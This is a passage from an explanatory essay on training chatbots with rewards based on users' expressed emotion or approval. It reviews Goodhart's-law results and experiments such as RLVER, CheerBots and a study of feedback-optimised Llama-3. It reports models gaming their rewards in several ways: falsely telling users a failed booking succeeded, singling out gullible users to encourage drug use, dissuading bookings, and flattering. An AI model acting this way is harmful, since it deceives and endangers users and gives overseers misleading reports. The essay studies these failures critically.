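A third group of results concerns the error in the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true value plus error. If the error is independent of the true value and *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, stronger optimization keeps increasing the true value. If extreme errors are more common, a policy can earn an enormous reward without being any more useful than the original. A distress score that runs from 0 to 10 is fairly safe from extreme errors because its range is limited, but its error isn't independent of the true value. Reply A eased Ruth's distress by 1 point but led her to stop hiding 2 points of it, so the more a reply helps, the more the score may understate the help.

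Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Let G be the distress that a reply really eases and E the extra drop in the score, from masking or a change of tone. If both follow bell curves, each further point of score reduction goes with about

[Var(G) + Cov(G, E)] / Var(G + E)

points of real relief. Suppose E varies twice as much as G, with variances of 4 and 1. If they are unrelated, each point on the score brings 0.2 points of relief. With a correlation of -0.4 between them, it brings 0.06. At -0.6 the figure is -0.08, so lowering the score makes people feel slightly worse. The sign changes at -0.5, or in general when the correlation is more negative than the ratio of the two standard deviations (here 1/2). Majka and El-Mhamdi show that optimization keeps improving the goal whenever G varies more than E. A distress score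 would meet this condition only if replies differed more in how much they help than in how much they change what people are willing to say.

Optimizing a score can also do harm when the score leaves out things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which these things compete for limited resources. In their example of a content feed, the designer values four things, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Sharing resources equally gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system told to maximize only two of them raises each to 7.1 and lets the others fall, to zero if that is their minimum, for a total of 14.1. They prove that if the neglected things can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. If Ruth spends an evening being soothed by a chatbot instead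 of seeing her sister, the detector scores only the chat. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the goal regularly as the neglected things decline.

### The case for optimizing anyway

Attempts to optimize a distress score may not all fail. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran 30,400 small simulations, such as moving around a grid, with proxies that differed from the true reward to varying degrees. Optimization eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 percent of them. They also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop. Their proxies were random blends of rewards, and no simulated user could learn to hide anything, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often distress scores would go wrong. Still, early optimization also brought a real improvement in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

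Light optimization can work because bad replies are rare at first. Suppose 20 percent of the replies that a chatbot drafts are helpful and lower the score by 1, and 1 percent are deflections that lower it by 2. The rest change nothing. If the software drafts *n* replies and sends the one expected to lower the score most, the user gets:

| Drafts (*n*) | Helpful reply | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
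| 4 | 57% | 4% |
| 16 | 83% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

Using the score to choose among 4 drafts nearly triples the share of helpful replies, but using it to choose among 256 almost eliminates them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for far more capable systems. In those systems, unlimited pursuit of a fixed outcome tends towards catastrophe, while the right limit on capability produces something valuable.

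The argument for light optimization is that training won't search far enough to find the deflections, even though they would score best if found. It also depends on helpful replies lowering the score, which they did not do for Ruth. If help makes people open up, as reply A did, even using the score to choose between two drafts favours the wrong one, and optimizing less only reduces the harm. A developer can test this before training by giving randomly chosen users different replies, asking them privately how they feel, and checking whether the replies that lower the score are the ones that help.

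The other defence is that real help is sometimes the easiest way to lower the score. This assumes that replies don't change masking, or at least that changing it is no easier than helping. If Ruth had masked 2 points whatever the chatbot wrote, reply A would have scored 3 and reply B 4, and the optimizer would have picked A. The defence seems plausible for a customer who is annoyed about a missing refund. He has no reason to hide his annoyance from the shop, and sending the money is the quickest way to get a pleasant message from him. For a man whose wife has just died, no reply will lower D much by the next message, so a chatbot rewarded for a lower score can get the reward only by changing how he writes, or by losing him as a user.

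## Systems trained on users' expressed emotion

The first researchers to use callers' moods as an immediate reward studied callers who wanted something specific and got annoyed when a machine kept asking what it was.

### Callers asking about buses

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, started from recorded calls to an automated bus information service. Their baseline system learned by reinforcement learning. It earned 20 points for completing the caller's request, lost 10 for failing, and lost 1 for every turn along the way. They then replaced the 1-point charge on turns where the caller showed some sign of mood with

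−5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive),

where each P is a probability from a sentiment detector. A caller who is 80 percent likely to be annoyed and 20 percent likely to be neutral costs the system 4.2 points.

Annotators labelled only 10 of the 517 turns used to train the detector as positive, so the system could gain almost entirely by not annoying callers rather than by pleasing them. In the training experiment, the detector inferred annoyance from interruptions, repeated questions, button presses in place of speech, and requests to start over, without using the callers' words. The callers were simulated, and each simulated turn took these signs from a recorded call that had gone the same way up to that point.

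With the best version of the reward, the system completed 94.3 percent of requests, compared with 92.4 percent for the baseline, and calls were shorter. The mood signal may explain only part of this improvement. Nearly two thirds of the simulated turns had no matching recorded call. In the simplest version, Shi and Yu used signs of mood from a random call for these turns, and the system still completed 93.8 percent of requests. A higher average penalty per turn would push any system to finish sooner, whether or not the penalty reflected how the caller felt.

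These are favourable conditions for an emotion reward. The system's repeated questions caused much of the annoyance, so asking fewer of them actually helped callers. The 20 points for a completed request kept the system from putting a pleasant mood ahead of the caller's request.

### Chatbots rewarded for pleasant replies

Open-ended conversation has no errand to complete. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, built more than 40 small chatbots, let people talk to them on a website, and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. They then trained new chatbots on this fixed collection with a reward made up of seven parts:

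| What earned reward | How software measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asked a question | Question words and question marks in its reply | 15.7% |
| The person laughed | Number of times "ha" appeared | 15.3% |
| The person wrote a lot | Number of words | 14.8% |
| The person's message was positive | Emojis that a neural network predicted for the text, each with a value | 14.2% |
| The person's mood improved | The most positive moment came after the most negative | 14.2% |
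| The reply stayed on topic | Similarity in meaning to the person's message | 13.8% |
| The conversation lasted | Number of turns | 12.0% |

Chatbots trained simply to maximize this total learned to ask a question in every reply and to always use the maximum length of 30 words or word pieces. One of them answered a greeting with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". Asking questions was the only part of the reward that did not depend on what the person did, so training reinforced it.

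The researchers penalized other versions for diverging from the original language model, the same kind of remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues later analysed. These chatbots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite, supportive and cheerful. The researchers had not planned for this change, so they measured it afterwards with lists of phrases they drew up, such as "you're not alone", "you'll be fine" and "it will get better". The chatbot trained only to make people laugh became the most supportive and cheerful, although it rarely made them laugh.

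Ninety paid workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them. The trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions than the original language model did, but their quality ratings were no higher, a pattern that Goodhart's law predicts. Jaques and colleagues conclude that the rewards did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

One exchange suggests how training on users' expressed emotion can reward cheerfulness. A person says only hello, the chatbot replies that it is "so happy that you're not alone", and the person thanks it and calls it very nice. Most people answer a kind remark politely, whatever their mood. A detector scores the thanks as positive, so the chatbot earns reward for changing the tone of the conversation.

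The experiment also provides the best argument for using expressed emotion. When the researchers trained a separate chatbot on each part of the reward, the one trained on positive sentiment got the highest total rating, 15.4 out of 35. The one trained on people's upvotes and downvotes of single replies got 13.0. The margins of error were about 1.5 points either way, so the ranking is uncertain, but sentiment has the practical advantage that every message people typed had a score, whereas they rarely voted.

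*CheerBots* used the change in emotion itself as the reward. Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CheerBots*, worked with about 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. A detector assigned each message an emotion with a *valence*, a number for how pleasant the emotion is, such as -0.12 for afraid and 0.85 for joyful. The reward was

valence of the speaker's last message − valence of the speaker's first message.

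The later messages came from a program trained to write like the speakers in the collection. The reward trained only the part of the chatbot that chose which emotion the next reply should express. Before this training, that part chose fairly evenly among the available emotions, but afterwards it favoured a few, such as joyful, proud and caring.

The reward training also made the chatbot worse at picking the original human reply out of 100 candidates, with its accuracy falling from 65 percent to 25 percent. But people who read short conversations rated its replies 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.33 before the training and 3.51 for the original human replies.

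An example from Jhan and colleagues shows the kind of reply the reward encourages. A speaker says he had a job interview and didn't feel prepared. Five of the six replies shown, including the original human one, ask him a question, such as how it went or whether he got the job. The people who continued these conversations answered with bad news or described what had gone wrong. The sixth reply, from the chatbot that earned the most reward, suggests that the interview may have gone better than he thought and that he gained some experience anyway. The response to it was "Thanks for the encouragement".

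A reward based on valence would rank the reassuring reply first, because it is the only one after which nobody mentions a failure. That reply may also be the kindest, and one example can't establish a pattern. But every attempt to find out what had happened led to a more negative message, just as Ruth's score rose when someone took her seriously.

### A simulated user with a mood score

In the most ambitious of these experiments, the simulated user reports its own feelings. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had the language model DeepSeek-V3 play people looking for support. Each simulated person had a detailed character, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how the reply had made the person feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the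 person's next message to fit. The reward for a whole conversation was

final emotion score / 100.

The conversations lasted up to ten turns and covered 500 scenarios on eight topics. The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on 100 new scenarios with the same simulator, and on everyday chat for comparison:

| Model | Support score | Support conversations that ended below 10 | Everyday chat score |
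|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

The trained model matched GPT-4o, a far larger model, on the kind of conversation it had practised, but was still 19 points behind in everyday chat. Some of the gain is therefore probably specific to this type of scenario or this simulator. The training did little damage elsewhere, since the model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6.

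The reasoning step required the model to plan each reply before writing it. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without it tended to settle on safe, generic phrases such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". These phrases suit almost any trouble, so they can earn a little reward in almost any conversation. Jaques and colleagues had listed "You're not alone" as a supportive expression six years earlier, after a different reward made a different kind of chatbot more supportive.

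The version without reasoning was also told to reply briefly and casually, which may have encouraged stock phrases. But it can't have offered only reassurance, because it stood out for proposing concrete solutions when an AI judge rated the models on five skills. With a second training algorithm, the reasoning step mattered much less (72.0 against 68.3).

Praise and what the researchers call deep empathy became much more common in the models' replies during training, while advice stayed rare. Deep empathy includes restating the person's problem and sharing a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to invent. At the start of training, giving advice lowered the simulated person's score by about 4 points on average. By the end, the little advice the best model gave raised the score. That model had apparently learned when advice is welcome, a conversational skill that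 goes beyond flattery.

The simulated person's hidden intention determines what counts as success. In the case the researchers print in full, the person wants sincere praise and proof that the other speaker is determined to help, so praise is the right answer by construction. Whether praise would also be right for a man who praises himself to avoid facing a debt depends on what the scenario's author decided he wants.

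### How the designers answer the charge of gaming

Wang and colleagues expected the objection that their model had learned to exploit its reward, and they offer several replies. They first argue that the emotion score is deterministic and open to inspection. The simulator derives each change in the score from the person's character, goals and conversation, and records the reasons, whereas a learned reward model produces a number that nobody can explain.

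This answers a worry about noise and hidden quirks, but it doesn't show that the score measures people accurately, since a scale that is always 3 kilograms off is deterministic too. The researchers also report that the score correlates strongly with ratings of empathy and with a standard questionnaire on the quality of a helping relationship. Both measure how good the support is rather than how the person feels afterwards.

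The researchers' second response was to vary the simulated people's characters and intentions, to keep a model from learning one trick that works on all of them. But one language model plays every part, so they all share its habits. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that many language models are too agreeable when they play people in conversation, so they retrained their own model on real dialogues.

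Hong and colleagues also tested how far success with simulated people carries over to real people. Their chatbot tried to persuade people to give up to $2 to a children's charity. Simulated people gave an average of $0.85 after talking with it, compared with $0.64 for the next best chatbot. With fifteen real volunteers, the averages were $0.57 and $0.52. The lead shrank from 21 cents to 5, which could be chance with so few people. Hong and colleagues point out that half of their simulated people were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the volunteers, and that their chatbot was best with such people.

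Third, a model can sometimes raise its reward just by writing more, but Wang and colleagues found that their best models did not generally write longer replies than the others while their scores were improving. This rules out length as the shortcut, but the models could still have raised their scores through praise.

For the most informative check, which the researchers ran for a different purpose, they built a second simulator whose people were harder to please and kept more of their thoughts and feelings to themselves. These simulated people expressed emotions and needs at a rate of 63.6 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for those in the standard simulator.

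| Simulator used in training | Reasoning step | Score with standard people | Score with reserved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reserved | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Reserved | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The best model's score fell 20 points with reserved people like Ruth. Training on such people made models worse, even at talking to them. The researchers suspect that reserved people give a model too little feedback to learn from early in training. A chatbot that learns from real conversations may have the same difficulty with users who habitually say "fine".

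### Emotion and task success as joint rewards

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, returned to errands, such as finding a train or booking a hotel, where a researcher can check whether the user got what he wanted. Their reward compares replies with one another. The system drafts six replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion that counts as +1, 0 or -1. Each reply then earns its *emotion advantage*:

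(its own score − average score of the six) / standard deviation of the six.

If one of six replies pleases the simulated user, one annoys him and four leave him neutral, the average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.58. The pleasing reply gets a reward of 1.73, the annoying one gets −1.73, and the neutral ones get 0. If all six replies get the same reaction, the system learns nothing from them.

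This design fixes one problem with raw sentiment, which penalizes a system for talking to unhappy people. All six replies answer the same person at the same moment, so her habitual tone and gloomy topic cancel out when the replies are compared. The system still has an incentive to change her tone, though. Of the two replies to Ruth, the one that led her to say less would still have had the advantage.

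The researchers trained versions of the system with different rewards and ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each:

| Reward, after learning from examples | Tasks completed | Average user sentiment | Details left out or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

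When emotion was the only reward, simulated users expressed the most positive sentiment and the system completed the fewest tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the system got positive reactions even when its replies left out or made up information. For example, a user told that a train leaves at nine would be pleased even if no such train existed. Adding a reward for task success more than reversed the drop in task completion, but kept only a small part of the gain in sentiment.

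The result did not hold for every model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker language model, the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.5 to 49.8 percent. Expressed emotion and task success often go together, as they did for the bus callers, and whether they still do under optimization seems to depend on the shortcuts a particular model finds.

Feng and colleagues also asked real people how they felt, which is rare in this literature. Paid workers completed an assigned task with one of the systems, then rated their own sentiment from very negative to very positive. Users of the system trained with both rewards averaged 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the version without emotion modelling or reward training. In the first group, 90 of 99 people said the system had given them everything they needed, compared with 86 of 98 in the second. The researchers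 mark neither difference as statistically significant, but they do mark the larger sentiment gap with an older system, which averaged 3.86.

In the logs, the trained system asked for clarification in 72.7 percent of conversations, compared with 53.1 percent otherwise, and ended warmly in 22.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent. Asking for a missing departure time is useful. The warm endings came just before the workers rated how they felt, and may have raised the ratings a little without improving how the task went. The new habits sometimes got in the way, as when the system asked a user again which day he wanted to travel after he had what he needed and had said "ok cool thanks!"

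This test is limited as evidence about distress. The workers had no stake in the trains they were looking up, and they wrote very differently from the simulated users, with openings as short as "Train." No people tried the version trained on emotion alone, which had made simulated users happiest but helped them least.

### Approval as the reward

A chatbot can influence a user's deliberate judgments, such as a thumbs-up, as well as cheerful messages that may be only a reflex. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, to earn approval from simulated users. Between rounds of conversations, the model learned from the replies that these users had rated especially well or badly.

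In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight or a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give poor ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to give that encouragement.

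Few real users would reward such a reply, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. They described most users as independent and a small share as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only the second group approved of harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize its members from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the others sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

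Such a model could pass an audit that checks only average outcomes. Suppose training makes 98 percent of users feel 0.2 points better on a 10-point scale and the other 2 percent feel 3 points worse. The average still improves by about 0.14 points. A random sample of 500 users would include only about ten of those harmed, and the service would have to look at them separately to notice the harm.

Williams and colleagues found that adding standard safety examples did little to prevent harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original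 on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The researchers acknowledge that they used no real users, but argue that the simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority. That is a fair defence of their finding that a model can single people out. How often this would happen in a deployed chatbot depends on how many people reward harmful replies, and the simulation assumes that number.

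In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company said it had added a related reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that a large developer's tests can fail to stop the release of a more flattering model.

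### Whether such training mutes distress

The experiments support some conclusions firmly. Training on emotion or approval reliably raises the score. Where a reply could raise the score without helping, models found such replies, including constant questions, false bookings and pleasant news about trains. The concern about distress is more specific, namely that a chatbot would teach unhappy people to say less about it. None of these experiments tested that:

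| Experiment | Whose reaction earned the reward | Who took part in the test | Did anyone ask people how they felt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Yu | Simulated callers | Simulated callers | No |
| Jaques and colleagues | Real people | Paid workers, who rated the chatbots | No |
| Jhan and colleagues | A simulated speaker | Readers, who rated conversations | No |
| Wang and colleagues | A simulated person | Simulated people | No |
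| Feng and colleagues | A simulated user | Simulated users and paid workers | Yes, after an assigned errand |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users | No |

In *RLVER*, the simulator first decides how the person feels and then writes a message to match. The reward comes from the feeling, so muting, where a reply makes the person say less while feeling just as bad, would earn nothing. Feeling is the right quantity to reward, but software can read it directly only in a simulated person. A company that continued the training on real users would have to replace the emotion score with a text detector or the users' own reports. With a detector, a reply could again earn reward by changing what users write without changing how they feel.

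Hong and colleagues come closer to basing the reward on distress that real people feel. To train a counselling chatbot, they started from 1,053 real conversations in which people seeking help had rated the strength of their own negative emotion, from 1 to 5, before and after. One language model then rewrote the less effective replies with hindsight, another generated a continuation of each conversation, and a third estimated the rating that the person would have given. The enlarged collection was five times the size of the original. Supplementing scarce self-reports in this way reintroduces a detector, because about four fifths of the ratings were a model's estimates from generated text.

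The case for expecting muting is therefore an inference. Cheerful and reassuring replies earned reward in several of these experiments, polite people answer them politely, and a detector cannot tell politeness from relief. A plausible objection is that people in real distress don't respond politely. Some chatbot users who received scripted crisis messages got angry and said so. Anger raises a distress score, so a chatbot that offered such people hollow comfort would lose reward and learn to stop.

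The disagreement comes down to how many users protest a hollow reply and how many go quiet. Suppose such a reply raises protesters' distress scores by 2 points and lowers the scores of those who withdraw by 1.5. If 3 in 10 protest, the average score falls by 0.45, and training reinforces the hollow reply. If 5 in 10 protest, the average rises by 0.25, and training discourages it. The two effects cancel when about 43 percent protest. People who already mask their distress are presumably the least likely to protest, so a chatbot that can tell users apart, as Williams and colleagues' model did, could learn to listen to those who complain and soothe everyone else.
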